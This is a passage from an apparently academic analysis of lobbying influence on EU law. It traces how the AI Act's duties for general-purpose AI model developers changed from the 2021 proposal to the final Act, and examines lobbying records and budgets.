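The study also begins when the Commission publishes a proposal, so it would miss any earlier success business had in keeping the rules it most feared out of that proposal. Dür and colleagues acknowledge this, but note that business often strongly opposed the proposals in their sample, so it had hardly dictated them. *Why citizen groups outpace business in EU agenda-setting* gives them some support. Using interviews and media coverage on 56 EU issues, Stevens found that citizen groups had more influence than business over what reached the agenda, but only when those groups attracted media attention.

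The sample leans towards issues that the press noticed, where business probably does worse. On the 39 issues where no citizen group lobbied, business had an average score of 7.7. The sample also relies on Commission officials, who have their own view of events, to describe the groups' positions. Researchers checked 251 of these positions against the groups' written submissions, which closely matched the officials' accounts.

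A less obvious problem is that the formula can never give an actor that wants no change a score above zero, because any new law moves the outcome away from its preferred position. More than a third of the business actors wanted no change. Dropping all such actors from the analysis didn't change the findings, so the formula alone does not produce the result, but it does affect what "losing" means. On the typical issue, business stood at 27, citizen groups at 100 and the outcome at 50. Business was closer to the final law than citizen groups were, but citizen groups had gained far more compared with having no law. Someone who cares about how strict the rules are might call that a good result for business.

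### Evidence that business does better

Dür and colleagues say the two earlier studies closest to theirs are by Mahoney and by Klüver, both of which concluded that the type of group makes no difference to success. Mahoney asked randomly chosen lobbyists which issue they had worked on most recently, and recorded whether the outcome on each of the resulting 26 issues reflected what the active groups wanted. Part of the disagreement may come from how researchers measure success. *Measuring Lobbying Success Spatially* (2014) reports that assessments of success depend on whether they take a reversion point into account. In *The Political Influence of Business in the European Union*, Dür, Marshall and Bernhagen later made a milder claim than in 2015, that business is no more influential than other interests.

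#### Money

Stevens and De Bruycker (2020), in *How wealthy lobby groups benefit from a silent media*, studied whether money buys influence by surveying 183 lobbyists who had worked on 41 EU issues. They counted a group as influential if it considered itself influential and at least one other group agreed. On issues with little media coverage, they estimated that a group with one employee had a 3 per cent chance of being influential, and a group with 50 employees a 70 per cent chance. On heavily covered issues, the small group's chance rose to 25 per cent and the large group's fell to 7 per cent.

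They illustrate this with the proposed tax on financial transactions, which received a lot of coverage. A savings banks' association with more than 30 staff in Brussels had no influence on it, while a development network with five staff had some. These findings are based on participants' judgments, so they may partly reflect reputation, and the exact percentages are less reliable than the overall pattern. Rich groups are also not always business groups. In Dür and colleagues' data, citizen groups had more staff than business associations, although that comparison excludes individual companies.

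#### Quiet politics

A related argument concerns what the political scientist Culpepper calls "quiet politics". As *Platform lobbying* (Gorwa, Lechowski and Schneiß, 2024) explains it, policymakers who face a complex issue may leave the details to industry experts, who then help write the rules for their own companies. This becomes harder once the public pays attention, because industry's mere involvement can make a policy look illegitimate.

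Politicians who seek independent advice about lobbyists' claims may get advice that also draws on lobbyists. Marshall (2012), in *Organised Interest Representation and the European Parliament*, found that rapporteurs rely on officials in their committee's secretariat to check what lobbyists tell them, and that those officials got their expertise from among the same lobbyists. If only a few companies understand a subject, their version of the facts may reach a rapporteur twice, the second time from an official who seems neutral.

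These findings are compatible with those of Dür and colleagues, who also found that business does better when there is less open conflict. But conflict, media coverage and technical difficulty don't always go together. A law can get heavy press coverage while hardly anyone outside the industry follows a particular definition in it.

### The vans case

In 2011 the EU adopted limits on carbon dioxide emissions from new vans. The Parliament accepted a weaker target than the Commission had proposed. Business should have done badly, because environmental groups had lobbied against the car makers and the Parliament was a full co-legislator with a reputation for defending the environment. Rasmussen, in *Is the European Parliament still a policy champion for environmental interests?*, used drafts, lobbying letters and 27 interviews to find out why the Parliament accepted the weaker target.

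The main dispute was over the limit on average emissions that manufacturers' new vans would have to meet by 2020. A higher number means a weaker limit.

| Position | Grams of CO2 per km |
|---|---|
| Environmental groups | 125 |
| Commission's proposal | 135 |
| Parliament's environment committee | 140 |
| Final law | 147 |
| Rapporteur's first draft | 150 |
| Council's opening position | 155 |
| European car makers' association | 160 |

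The final law also cut the penalty for exceeding the limit from €120 to €95 per gram. Whether the law counts as a success for industry depends on the reference point. Compared with the Commission's proposal, the car makers gained 12 of the 25 grams they had asked for, or about half. But they lost compared with having no limit, which is closer to how Dür and colleagues measure success, because the car makers had questioned from the start whether vans needed one.

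It is harder to say whether the car makers caused the change. Everyone Rasmussen interviewed agreed that the target would have been closer to the Commission's figure without the industry's lobbying, and an official who drafted the proposal had no doubt. But 147 is almost exactly halfway between the Parliament's 140 and the Council's 155, so ordinary bargaining could explain the last step. Germany, which was very reluctant to go below 155, agreed to 147 after getting a concession on subsidies for closing coal mines. If the industry had influence, it probably came earlier, when governments and members of the Parliament were forming their positions. Rasmussen found that the German car industry strongly influenced German members in particular.

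Rasmussen also attributes the weaker target to how the Parliament worked. Its rapporteur aimed from the start for a figure the Council could accept, rather than opening with an ambitious one and bargaining down. The environment committee also had to work closely with the industry committee, which gave more weight to the car makers' concerns. Rasmussen finds the rapporteur's strategy a more compelling explanation than the imbalance in lobbying. On other laws too, a Parliament that wants a quick deal may weaken its own demands before any lobbyist asks.

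The case also shows that comparing a group's demands with the final law can be a misleading way to measure its influence. Greenpeace had called for compulsory speed limiters in vans, and the final law didn't include them. But Greenpeace had hoped that the Parliament would at least use the idea as a bargaining chip to get a stricter emissions target, so counting the omission as a straightforward defeat would misread its aims.

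The clearest sign of influence came from a narrow request by Jaguar Land Rover, which wanted an exemption for manufacturers that sell few vans. Earlier drafts of the Commission's proposal had contained one, but the environment commissioner removed it. The company spent August 2009 lobbying the offices of other commissioners, and the Commission restored the exemption a few days before publishing the proposal. Part of this account comes from the company, but the request, the timing and the result are consistent with successful lobbying. A study that starts from the published proposal would miss this kind of influence.

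### Recent digital laws

The EU's recent laws on large technology companies offer a closer comparison with the AI Act, since Google, Meta and Microsoft also develop general-purpose AI models. Before the EU adopted its data protection regulation, an early example of these laws, Dür, Bernhagen and Marshall predicted in *Contrary to popular opinion, business actors are less successful than citizen groups* that it would pass despite opposition from Google, Facebook and Microsoft. They expected the final version to be weaker than the Commission's proposal but still a loss for the companies.

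The Digital Markets Act restricts how the largest online platforms can treat competitors and business customers. In *The Limited Success of Big Tech Lobbying in the EU*, Tarrant and Cowen argue that the platforms spent heavily on lobbying but failed to weaken the law's main provisions. By their account, officials didn't trust the platforms, and many European businesses saw them as a threat and would not vouch for them. The platforms were also major employers and investors in only a few smaller countries with little voting power. This explanation calls for some caution because Cowen is a lawyer who acts for the platforms' opponents, and because it relies partly on a poll of Brussels insiders that he and Tarrant call unscientific.

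The Digital Services Act governs how platforms handle the content their users post. In *Platform power and regulatory capture in digital governance*, Kausche and Weiss argue that the law was meant to constrain large platforms but instead confirmed their position as gatekeepers of the internet. In their view, the platforms prevailed by quietly shaping the options policymakers chose from. Comparing demands with outcomes can easily miss this kind of influence, because the companies have already affected which demands count as realistic.

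Gorwa and colleagues studied lobbying on the same law using official records and documents released under freedom of information requests. Google disclosed 33 meetings with the Commission in 2020, including several with commissioners. A holiday rentals association that asked to see Margrethe Vestager, the Commission's executive vice-president, got a meeting with a lower-ranking member of her staff instead. Large platforms also funded groups that claimed to represent start-ups and small businesses, which made opposition to the law look broader than it was. But the industry was divided, and Spotify helped launch a coalition of companies that wanted stricter rules for app stores.

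Gorwa and colleagues did not try to measure what this lobbying achieved, and they suspect it may be impossible. Even if researchers knew every participant's position throughout the negotiations, they would struggle to connect a change of position to a particular meeting. They also warn that campaign groups tend to publicise cases where companies seem to have got their way, rather than those where policymakers turned them down. Reading only such reports would make corporate lobbying look more effective than it is.

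### Why the AI Act is a puzzle

Dür and colleagues found that business does worst when a proposal is highly contested and the Parliament is a full co-legislator. Both conditions applied to the AI Act's rules for model developers. The release of ChatGPT had also drawn public attention to the subject, which should have reduced the advantage of a large lobbying budget. This research therefore predicts that the developers would lose, so any retreat from the Parliament's text in their favour needs an explanation.

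The choice of reference point may be part of the answer. Developers that wanted no binding duties lost compared with having no AI Act, but they could still have gained compared with the Parliament's June 2023 mandate, just as the car makers gained compared with the Commission's proposal on vans.

The Commission was also a less certain ally for the Parliament than in the cases covered by the 2015 study. In those cases, it had an interest in getting its own proposals adopted, but the duties for model developers did not come from the Commission.

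The debate was very public, but attention may not have extended to technical details such as the computing threshold, which the companies that train these models understand better than almost anyone else. Quiet politics was therefore still possible on those details.

Finally, some national governments supported the developers' position. Tarrant and Cowen thought the platforms failed on the Digital Markets Act partly because they lacked allies in countries with many votes. On foundation models, France, Germany and Italy all opposed the Parliament's approach, whatever their reasons.

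## Tracing the duties through successive drafts

The Commission's proposal of April 2021 contained no duties for developers of general-purpose models. Later drafts added a long list that applied to every developer. By December 2023 the list was shorter, and most of the demanding duties applied only to the largest models. The final Act is therefore stricter than the Commission's proposal but, on several points, looser than the Parliament's mandate.

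### The first drafts, 2021 and 2022

The European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation laying down harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2021) sorted uses of AI into four levels of risk, from minimal to unacceptable. A company that trained a language model would have had the duties for high-risk systems only if it also marketed the model for a high-risk purpose. One recital mentioned suppliers of pre-trained models, but said only that they should cooperate "as appropriate" with the companies using them.

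Slovenia held the Council presidency in the second half of 2021 and wrote the first Council text to name general-purpose AI. Its draft of 29 November 2021 added an Article 52a, which left general-purpose systems outside the law unless someone used them for a purpose it covered. *Slovenian presidency proposal to exclude GPAI from scope* (2021), from the digital policy think tank Open Future, quotes the accompanying recital, under which putting such a system on the market "should not, as such, trigger any of the requirements". Brussels Privacy Hub's *How the EU Council is rewriting the AI Act* also treats the article as an exclusion. The article probably changed less than "exclusion" suggests, because the Commission's proposal already tied duties to a system's intended purpose, but it made clear that the developer of a general-purpose system had no duties of its own.

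France took over the presidency in January 2022 and reversed this position. France's May 2022 draft deleted Article 52a and added duties for general-purpose systems that "may be used as high risk AI systems", according to Open Future's *French presidency proposal to include GPAI in scope* (2022). The draft's definition also covered open-source systems (Council of the EU, 2022). France proposed this six months before OpenAI released ChatGPT, so the idea of regulating general-purpose AI wasn't simply a reaction to it.

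The Council's mandate of December 2022 kept the French approach in its Article 4b. General-purpose systems that might be used for high-risk purposes would have to meet the Act's high-risk requirements, including risk management and data governance. These requirements would apply only after the Commission had adapted them through implementing acts, detailed rules it adopts under the supervision of national experts. According to Agence Europe's *Artificial intelligence, EU Council adopts its position for future interinstitutional negotiations*, an earlier Czech draft already contained this arrangement. A developer could avoid the duties by excluding all high-risk uses in its instructions, if it did so in good faith.

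It is hard to say how strict the Council's mandate was, because the high-risk requirements were demanding but nobody had yet written the version that would apply to general-purpose systems. This makes it harder to claim that the final Act moved towards the Council's position, since the Council had left much of that position to be decided later.

### The Parliament's Article 28b

The Parliament regulated the model itself. Inside Privacy's *EU Parliament's AI Act Proposals Introduce New Obligations for Foundation Models* (2023) quotes its definition of a foundation model as one "trained on broad data at scale", designed for general output and adaptable to many tasks. Article 28b of the June 2023 mandate required the provider of any such model to:

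- identify and reduce foreseeable risks to health, safety, fundamental rights, the environment, democracy and the rule of law, and document the risks it could not remove;
- use only training data subject to appropriate governance, including checks for unsuitable sources and bias;
- achieve appropriate levels of performance, predictability, interpretability, safety and cybersecurity throughout the model's life;
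- reduce energy use and build in the means to measure and log it;
- write technical documentation and instructions for companies building on the model;
- run a quality management system and register the model in an EU database.

Providers of models used to generate text, images or similar content also had to build in safeguards against illegal output, tell users that they were dealing with AI, and publish a summary of the copyrighted material used in training.

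The May 2023 version required providers to meet its obligations before releasing a model. The law firm Fieldfisher called these obligations "extremely far-reaching" in *The proposed regulation of AI foundation models and generative purpose AI*. It thought models such as OpenAI's GPT-3 and Google's PaLM 2 would probably have had to leave the market at once if the version had been in force. This is one firm's opinion, and much would have depended on how regulators read words like "appropriate".

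Article 28b had only one tier, so a small laboratory that released a modest foundation model had the same duties as OpenAI, even if the model had a free licence. This was a reason unrelated to protecting large companies for wanting to revise the text.

The Parliament had considered the amount of computing power used in training, though. An April 2023 working draft, *Compromise Proposal on GPAI* (2023), defined "large training runs" as those needing computing resources "above a very high threshold". The June mandate kept the term and tasked a proposed AI Office with setting the threshold and monitoring such runs, but Article 28b placed no additional duties on developers whose training crossed it.

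### The Spanish presidency's tiers

Additional duties for the most capable models appeared in October 2023. On 17 October, the Spanish presidency sent national ambassadors a note, the Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), which described possible compromises, or "landing zones", but proposed no legal wording. The note divided the duties among three groups.

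Every provider of a foundation model would document the model and its training, evaluate it with standardised tests, give information to the companies building on it, and let those companies test it.

Providers of "very capable" foundation models would also assess and reduce risks, including systemic ones. They would submit their models to regular red-teaming, in which outside testers vetted by the AI Office try to make a model fail or behave dangerously. Independent auditors or researchers would regularly check whether providers were meeting their transparency duties.

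Providers of general-purpose systems used "at scale" would also have needed outside red-teaming and a system for managing risk. The presidency suggested defining "at scale" as 10,000 business users or 45 million end users. The provider of a chatbot built on an average model could therefore have faced heavy duties simply because many people used it.

Six weeks later the presidency circulated draft articles in a note dated 28 November, also titled *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (Council of the EU, 2023). By then France, Germany and Italy had circulated a non-paper favouring self-regulation for foundation models. The presidency told the ambassadors that its new text contained "only very limited obligations".

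The November draft replaced "foundation model" with "general-purpose AI model" and divided these models into two tiers. A model entered the upper tier if its training used more than 10^26 operations or if at least 10,000 business users in the EU had registered to use it. The AI Office could also add a model with equivalent capabilities or impact. Providers in the upper tier had to assess and mitigate systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against cyberattacks. The draft no longer required outside red-teaming or regular independent audits. Developers could show compliance by following a Commission-approved code of practice.

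### From the November draft to the final Act

The negotiators changed the November draft. The Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), a January note in which Spain's successor, Belgium, explained the deal, describes several of the changes. A comparison of the draft articles with the final text shows others, which moved the rules in different directions.

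Some changes made the rules stricter. The computing threshold fell from 10^26 to 10^25 operations, which brought more models into the upper tier. The November definition of systemic risk listed national security, public policy and public health but not fundamental rights, which the final definition includes. Upper-tier providers must also consider risks that arise during a model's development, whereas the November draft mentioned only its release and use. The final duties for the upper tier, reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 55*, include adversarial testing, meaning attempts to provoke failures. The November draft required providers only to describe such tests if they had done them.

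Other changes reduced the duties. The November draft required every provider to evaluate its model, but the final Act requires this only for models in the upper tier. A model with 10,000 business users no longer enters that tier automatically, though Gstrein and colleagues note that the figure remains in an annex of criteria for the Commission to weigh when it decides whether to add a model. A duty to make AI-generated content detectable moved from the chapter on models to the Act's general transparency rules.

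The final Act also requires the Commission to update the threshold when necessary, whereas the November draft only allowed it to. The updates are now made through delegated acts, which either the Parliament or the Council can block, instead of implementing acts. The presidency had wanted to insist on implementing acts because they give national governments more say.

Governments kept arguing about the deal until the end of January 2024. Open Future's *Compromise text approved by the Member States* (2024) reports that France's last two objections concerned copyright transparency and a computing threshold it considered too low. France dropped both, and the ambassadors approved the text unanimously on 2 February. The chapter on general-purpose models, numbered 52a to 52e in January, became Articles 51 to 56.

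### What 10^25 operations means

Nobody can measure a model's potential for harm directly, so the Act uses the arithmetic performed in training as a stand-in. Researchers commonly estimate it for a large language model as follows:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

A token is a word or part of a word. For each token, training takes about two operations per parameter to make a prediction and about four more to work out how to adjust that parameter, which gives the factor of six.

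OpenAI's GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters and trained on about 300 billion tokens:

6 × (1.75 × 10^11) × (3 × 10^11) ≈ 3.2 × 10^23 operations

That is about one-thirtieth of the threshold. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, released in July 2024, has 405 billion parameters and trained on about 15.6 trillion tokens:

6 × (4.05 × 10^11) × (1.56 × 10^13) ≈ 3.8 × 10^25 operations

Llama 3.1's training compute is nearly four times the final threshold but well under the 10^26 in the November draft. Under that draft, it would have entered the upper tier only if it had 10,000 registered business users or the AI Office decided to place it there. Lowering the threshold from 10^26 to 10^25 means that a model of a given size crosses it after training on a tenth as much text.

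The Council of the EU describes 10^25 as higher than the Parliament initially wanted and lower than the 10^26 in the Council's mandate. Neither institution's original mandate contained a number. The Council's figure came from a revised mandate that ambassadors gave the presidency on 29 November and 1 December 2023, and the Parliament must have proposed its figure during the talks. The result looks like a compromise, but it's impossible to say how far each side moved without the Parliament's number.

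In its October note, the presidency called computing power a proxy based on "very recent research" into language models alone, and warned that more efficient models would make any fixed threshold outdated. To allow for this, the final Act lets providers contest the classification and lets the Commission add models below the threshold. The European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under AI Act* now lists the threshold as under review.

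### The duties side by side

The table lists the duties that each text placed on developers of general-purpose AI. The Council's mandate applied to systems rather than models, and the October column describes proposals that had no legal wording. The last column also gives the direction of change and the earlier text it is compared with.

| Duty | Commission proposal, April 2021 | Slovenian draft, November 2021 | Council mandate, December 2022 | Parliament mandate, June 2023 | Spanish tiers, October 2023 | Spanish draft, 28 November 2023 | Final Act, 2024 |
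|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | None | None | High-risk rules, after adaptation | All foundation models | Very capable models and widely used systems | Upper tier | Upper tier. *Narrowed from June 2023* |
| Independent testing | None | None | None | Independent experts, as an example of a suitable method | Vetted outside testers and independent audits | No regular duty; Commission may appoint experts | As in November. *Dropped as a regular duty since October 2023* |
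| Data governance | None | None | High-risk rules, after adaptation | Checks on sources and bias | Documentation of training | Description of data | Description of data and any bias checks. *Narrowed from June 2023* |
| Copyright | None | None | None | Public summary, generative models | Compliance measures and public summary | Policy and public summary | Policy and public summary, all models. *Widened from June 2023* |
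| Energy reporting | None | None | None | Measure, log and reduce use | None | Open question | Document known or estimated use. *Narrowed from June 2023* |
| Incident reporting | None | None | No specific duty | No specific duty | No specific duty | Upper tier | Upper tier. *Inserted in November 2023 and kept* |
| Open-source exemption | No duties to exempt | No duties to exempt | None | None for foundation models | None | Open question | No documentation duties below the upper tier. *Inserted after the June 2023 mandate* |
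| Maximum fine | None for models | None for models | €20m or 4% of turnover | €10m or 2% of turnover | No figure | Percentage left blank | €15m or 3% of turnover. *Raised from June 2023, cut from December 2022* |

#### Where the final Act is looser than the Parliament's mandate

The largest reduction concerns who must assess risk. Article 28b required every provider of a foundation model to look for foreseeable harms and reduce them. The final Act places no such general duty on providers whose models fall below the upper tier. The cybersecurity duty also narrowed, from all providers to those with upper-tier models.

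The data governance duty changed from checking datasets to documenting them. The Parliament's text barred developers from using a dataset unless they had taken appropriate measures to examine its sources and address bias. The final Act instead requires developers to describe where their data came from and any methods they used to detect bias. A developer that did little checking might have broken the Parliament's rule, but it can satisfy the final one by describing its checks accurately.

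The rules on energy use changed in a similar way. The October note left them out, and in November the presidency asked governments whether they could accept measurements of energy consumption in the codes of practice for upper-tier models. The final Act went further by requiring developers to include energy use in their technical documentation, though an estimate is enough. It dropped the Parliament's duty to reduce energy use. The European Commission's *Article 53*, the official text of the duties for all models, also lets the Commission specify how developers should measure and calculate the figures.

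The final chapter on general-purpose models also omits the Parliament's requirements to run a quality management system, register every model, make models predictable and interpretable, and build in safeguards against illegal output. The presidency had still raised the question of such safeguards in October. Gstrein and colleagues describe the final requirements as "somewhat relaxed" compared with the Parliament's version. That seems fair for models below the threshold, but the changes for the largest models were more mixed.

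The open-source exemption appears in no earlier text. The Parliament had exempted many open-source AI components from the Act but excluded foundation models from that exemption. In November the presidency asked governments whether they could accept an exemption for open-source models without systemic risk. The final version lifts the documentation duties for open-source providers below the upper tier but keeps their copyright duties.

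It is debatable how much the open-source exemption matters. Gstrein and colleagues point out that open-source developers already tend to publish extensive documentation, because other people need it to work on the code. But the exemption covers the whole documentation duty, including the description of training data and the energy figures, which releasing a model's weights does not reveal.

#### Independent testing

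The Parliament's Article 28b called for risks to be addressed "with appropriate methods such as with the involvement of independent experts", and used similar wording for model evaluation. The words "such as" would have let a provider argue that its own staff had used an equally suitable method.

The October note was much firmer and would have required regular tests of very capable models by people whom the AI Office had vetted. That requirement was gone by 28 November, and the final Act did not restore it. Upper-tier providers must carry out adversarial tests, but they may use their own employees. Instead of regular outside tests, the Act lets the Commission decide to evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, but only when the information it has received is insufficient or when it is investigating a systemic risk.

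This is the sharpest softening in the sequence when compared with the October note, but that note was a basis for discussion that neither the Council nor the Parliament had adopted as a position. The softening is smaller when compared with the Parliament's mandate.

#### Where the final Act matches or exceeds the mandate

Neither mandate's rules for general-purpose AI include a duty to report serious incidents. That duty entered the public drafts in November and stayed. Article 28b also contains no explicit duty to carry out adversarial tests, although the Parliament required "extensive testing" in general terms.

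The copyright duties grew between the Parliament's position and the final Act. The Parliament had wanted providers of generative models to summarize their protected training data. The final Act requires every provider of a general-purpose model to summarize its training content and to have a policy for respecting copyright holders who have opted out of having their work used. A recital softens the summary requirement slightly. The Council of the EU explains that the summary should be comprehensive "at a general level" rather than technically detailed, and should take account of trade secrets.

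Perhaps surprisingly, fines also rose compared with the Parliament's text. Sidley's *European Parliament Adopts AI Act Compromise Text Covering Foundation and Generative AI* (2023) reports that the Parliament increased the Act's top fines to €40 million or 7 per cent of turnover, but that ceiling was for banned uses of AI. For breaches of Article 28b, the Parliament's maximum was €10 million or 2 per cent. The final maximum in the European Commission's *Article 101* is €15 million or 3 per cent, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €100 billion, the ceiling rose from €2 billion to €3 billion.

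The negotiators instead softened the sanctions by delaying them. The Commission could not fine model providers in the first year the duties applied. Providers of models already on the market when the duties began to apply in August 2025 received two more years to make those models comply.

### Where the public record breaks off

Laloux and Delreux found that only about 4 per cent of the wording in an average EU law originates in trilogues. But negotiators and their staff wrote much of the chapter on general-purpose models there. Neither mandate contained two tiers of duties, a numerical computing threshold, a procedure for notifying the Commission of an upper-tier model, or the use of codes of practice to show compliance with these duties. The missing trilogue drafts are therefore especially important.

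The first gap runs from the fourth trilogue on 24 October to the draft of 28 November. In those five weeks officials turned the October ideas into legal articles, which no longer included outside red-teaming or regular audits. A Council note from November pointed ambassadors to the relevant rows of the four-column document on other topics but left foundation models for later. On 28 November the presidency said it had taken into account "most recent feedback from the delegations", meaning the national governments, but it did not name them or describe what they had asked for.

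There is also no public official draft from the days between the ambassadors' meeting on 1 December and the deal on 8 December. In that week the negotiators lowered the threshold, settled the open-source exemption and filled in the blank percentage for fines. The presidency's January note gives the results and sometimes the Council's starting position, but not the offers made in between.

The record of January 2024 is better, partly because of leaks. White & Case's *The pre-final text of the EU's AI Act leaked online* (2024) reports that an 892-page table comparing the institutions' texts was leaked on 22 January, followed by a 258-page version of the agreed law. Accounts differ on what negotiators were still discussing. The presidency described the month's technical work as bringing the recitals into line with the articles, but Sidley's *Unofficial Final Text of EU AI Act Released* (2024),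 drawing on EU officials, reports that the discussions mainly concerned the threshold for the most capable models. If the officials were right, governments were still contesting the most important number in the chapter a month after the political deal. Agence Europe's report *AI Act, Member States give green light to political agreement* cites a source as saying that few last-minute changes resulted.

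## Recording who lobbied, for what and with what access

Testing whether lobbying changed the AI Act requires a record of who contacted the negotiators and what they asked for. Most of the public evidence up to October 2023 comes from Corporate Europe Observatory, which counted meetings and used freedom of information requests to obtain companies' position papers. The group campaigns against corporate influence and wanted stricter rules for AI developers, so its interpretations need checking against the documents it released.

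### Counting the meetings

According to Corporate Europe Observatory's *Byte by byte*, published during the trilogues, members of the European Parliament (MEPs) reported 277 meetings on AI in 2023, 185 of them with companies and trade associations. Senior Commission officials held 97 meetings on AI: 84 with companies and trade associations, 12 with civil society and one with academics. Google had ten of the Commission meetings, two fewer than all civil society organisations combined.

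*The Lobbying Ghost in the Machine* (Schyns, 2023) counted 1,012 earlier MEP meetings for the same group. Google had the most, with 28, but the European consumer organisation BEUC came second with 18. Microsoft had 14, the digital rights network EDRi had 11 and Meta had 10.

*AI Regulation in the European Union* (Tallberg, Lundgren and Geith, 2023) analysed 505 written responses to a public consultation that the Commission held in 2020, before it proposed the Act.

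| Form of contact | Period | Total | Business share | Civil society share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Responses to the public consultation | February to June 2020 | 505 | 40% | 22% |
| MEP meetings | 2019 to 16 January 2023 | 1,012 | 56% | 13% |
| MEP meetings | January to 12 October 2023 | 277 | 67% | About 10% |
| Senior Commission meetings | 2023, end date not given | 97 | 87% | 12% |

Business had its smallest share in channels open to anyone and its largest in meetings that a senior official had to agree to. However, the figures cover different periods and subjects, and companies may have asked for more meetings. Businesses and their associations made up 62 per cent of the lobbying actors in the sample of EU laws that Dür and colleagues studied. By that rough benchmark, business's 67 per cent share of MEP meetings looks ordinary, but its 87 per cent share of senior Commission meetings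 looks high.

### Weak points in the counts

For the MEP figures, Corporate Europe Observatory used meeting records collected by Parltrack, a service that gathers the Parliament's public data. It kept the meetings whose title or related field mentioned AI in any language, then sorted the lobbyists into types such as industry, civil society and academia. This method misses a conversation about the AI Act that an MEP listed as "digital policy", and can include a meeting about AI in hospitals unrelated to foundation models. The group did not explain how it compiled its Commission figures.

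The "industry" category also mixes companies with opposing interests. Siemens and Bosch were among the ten lobbyists with the most MEP meetings in Schyns's count. Companies like these may build products on other firms' models, so they could gain from duties that oblige the models' developers to share information. A publishers' association that wanted developers to disclose their training data would count as a trade association. The 67 per cent is therefore not the share of meetings with opponents of the model duties.

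The timing of the meetings matters even more, because the two-thirds figure mostly describes lobbying over the Parliament's mandate and doesn't cover the weeks when outside testing disappeared from the drafts. Of the 277 MEP meetings, 225 took place before the Parliament voted on its mandate in June. The busiest month, with 67 meetings, was March, when the two rapporteurs proposed classing systems like ChatGPT as high-risk. The remaining 52 meetings came in the four months after the vote, and Corporate Europe Observatory doesn't give industry's share of those. The data stop on 12 October 2023, five days before the Spanish presidency sent governments its note on tiers.

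MEPs also left many meetings unreported. Schyns notes that only rapporteurs and shadow rapporteurs had to report them, and that some did so only after she contacted them. No member of the far-right Identity and Democracy group reported any meetings on AI. MEPs' assistants did not have to report theirs, although one told Schyns that lobbyists do better to meet the assistants, who do the drafting. The Parliament has since changed its reporting rules, but *MEPs and their lobby meetings, one year in* (Schmoland, Engelbrecht-Bogdanov and colleagues) points out that they still cover only scheduled meetings.

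Nobody knows which way these omissions bias the result. MEPs who are comfortable with corporate lobbying may report less of it, but informal contact with NGOs goes unrecorded too. The reported meetings suggest that lobbyists mostly met politicians likely to agree with them. In Schyns's data, the centre-right European People's Party and the liberal Renew group held 61 per cent of the industry meetings and 23 per cent of the civil society meetings. The Greens and the Left held nearly half of the civil society meetings and 13 per cent of the industry ones.

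In March 2024, Corporate Europe Observatory (2024) put the corporate share of senior Commission meetings in 2023 at 78 per cent, down from the earlier 87 per cent. It didn't explain the change, but the most likely reason is that the new figure covers the whole year. About 11 additional meetings would have lowered the share to 78 per cent if none were with companies, or about 30 if half were. The group may instead have reclassified some meetings, since it now referred to "corporate interests" rather than industry and trade associations. If later meetings explain the drop, companies had a smaller share of meetings towards the end of the negotiations than before, so the 87 per cent figure should not be used to describe the final weeks.

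The most serious gap concerns the Council, where national diplomats did not have to declare their meetings with lobbyists. Many member states also had no register that would reveal these meetings. Minutes of a Commission meeting in October 2021 record Facebook saying that it was in touch with member states about the Act, but do not name them. The meeting counts are therefore least informative about the Council, which matters most because the strongest objections to the Parliament's text came from governments.

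### Lobbying budgets

Corporate Europe Observatory's *Big Tech lobby power in Brussels continues to grow* (2023) reports that the digital industry's annual spending on EU lobbying rose from €97 million to €113 million. Agence Europe's *Companies in digital sector have substantially increased budget allocated to lobbying activities* (2023) dates the two figures to August 2021 and August 2023, and reports that ten of the 651 companies and associations accounted for almost €40 million. According to The Next Web's *Tech companies spend €113M per year on lobbying EU policies* (2023), Meta spent the most, at €8 million, and Apple doubled its budget to €7 million. Google spent €5.5 million and Microsoft €5 million.

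These budgets cover every EU law that affected the industry, including the Digital Services Act and the Digital Markets Act, and nobody has separated out the part spent on AI. Consumer prices in the EU rose by about as much over the same two years, so the 16.5 per cent increase represents little real growth. The figures show that the largest companies could afford to follow the AI Act in detail, but they are poor evidence of a surge in lobbying over foundation models.

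### What business wanted from AI regulation in general

It would be wrong to assume that companies opposed all regulation. The 2020 consultation asked respondents to rate, from 1 to 5, how important it was to have mandatory requirements on matters such as training data, record-keeping, accuracy and human oversight. Tallberg and colleagues averaged each respondent's answers and did the same for six questions about concerns, such as danger to safety or discrimination. These are their estimated averages:

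| Type of respondent | Concern about AI | Support for mandatory requirements |
|---|---|---|
| Business | 3.92 | 4.18 |
| Academic | 4.39 | 4.54 |
| NGO | 4.60 | 4.72 |
| Other, including trade unions and public authorities | 4.57 | 4.76 |

Business was less worried than the other groups and wanted lighter rules, but its average rating was still above "important". Tallberg and colleagues also found that the gap between business and everyone else was wider in countries with stronger commercial AI sectors. A government in such a country would therefore hear sharper disagreement at home, whether or not companies lobbied it in secret.

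The survey is a limited guide to 2023. It took place more than two years before ChatGPT, and its questions concerned AI in general rather than foundation models. Only 52 of the 201 business respondents worked in technology. It is also easy for a company to agree that human oversight is important before anyone has drafted a rule requiring it. Microsoft, for example, endorsed the AI Act's "vision and direction" six months after the Commission proposed it, but later sought to narrow several of its provisions.

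### What the developers asked for

OpenAI made its best-known request before the trilogues, in a seven-page paper it sent to Commission and Council officials in September 2022 (Perrigo, 2023, *OpenAI Lobbied the E.U. to Water Down AI Regulation*). OpenAI argued that GPT-3, the model that preceded ChatGPT, was not in itself a high-risk system. It objected to an amendment that would have classed a system as high-risk if people could mistake its output for human work, and said that labelling AI content would be enough. It also wanted to update its models quickly for safety reasons without waiting for a lengthy official assessment.

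The Parliament's mandate did not include that amendment. OpenAI told Perrigo that it supported the Parliament's separate category for foundation models. This outcome counts as a lobbying success, but it concerned the high-risk label and came before the late stage. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, was less satisfied with the draft law in May 2023. He said the company might "cease operating" in Europe if it couldn't comply, but soon withdrew the remark.

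During the trilogues, the main issue was which models should carry duties. Google wrote to governments in early September that the rules should cover only the most capable foundation models, and only when used for high-risk purposes. In October it set out its position at length in *Considerations regarding a tiered approach for foundation models and general purpose AI* (2023). There, Google asked negotiators to reject the tier for general-purpose systems used "at scale", although Corporate Europe Observatory reported that it wanted them to reject the tier for advanced models. For the most advanced models, Google proposed a code of practice written by the Commission with industry and experts, and said that any extra tier should depend on how a model performed in tests.

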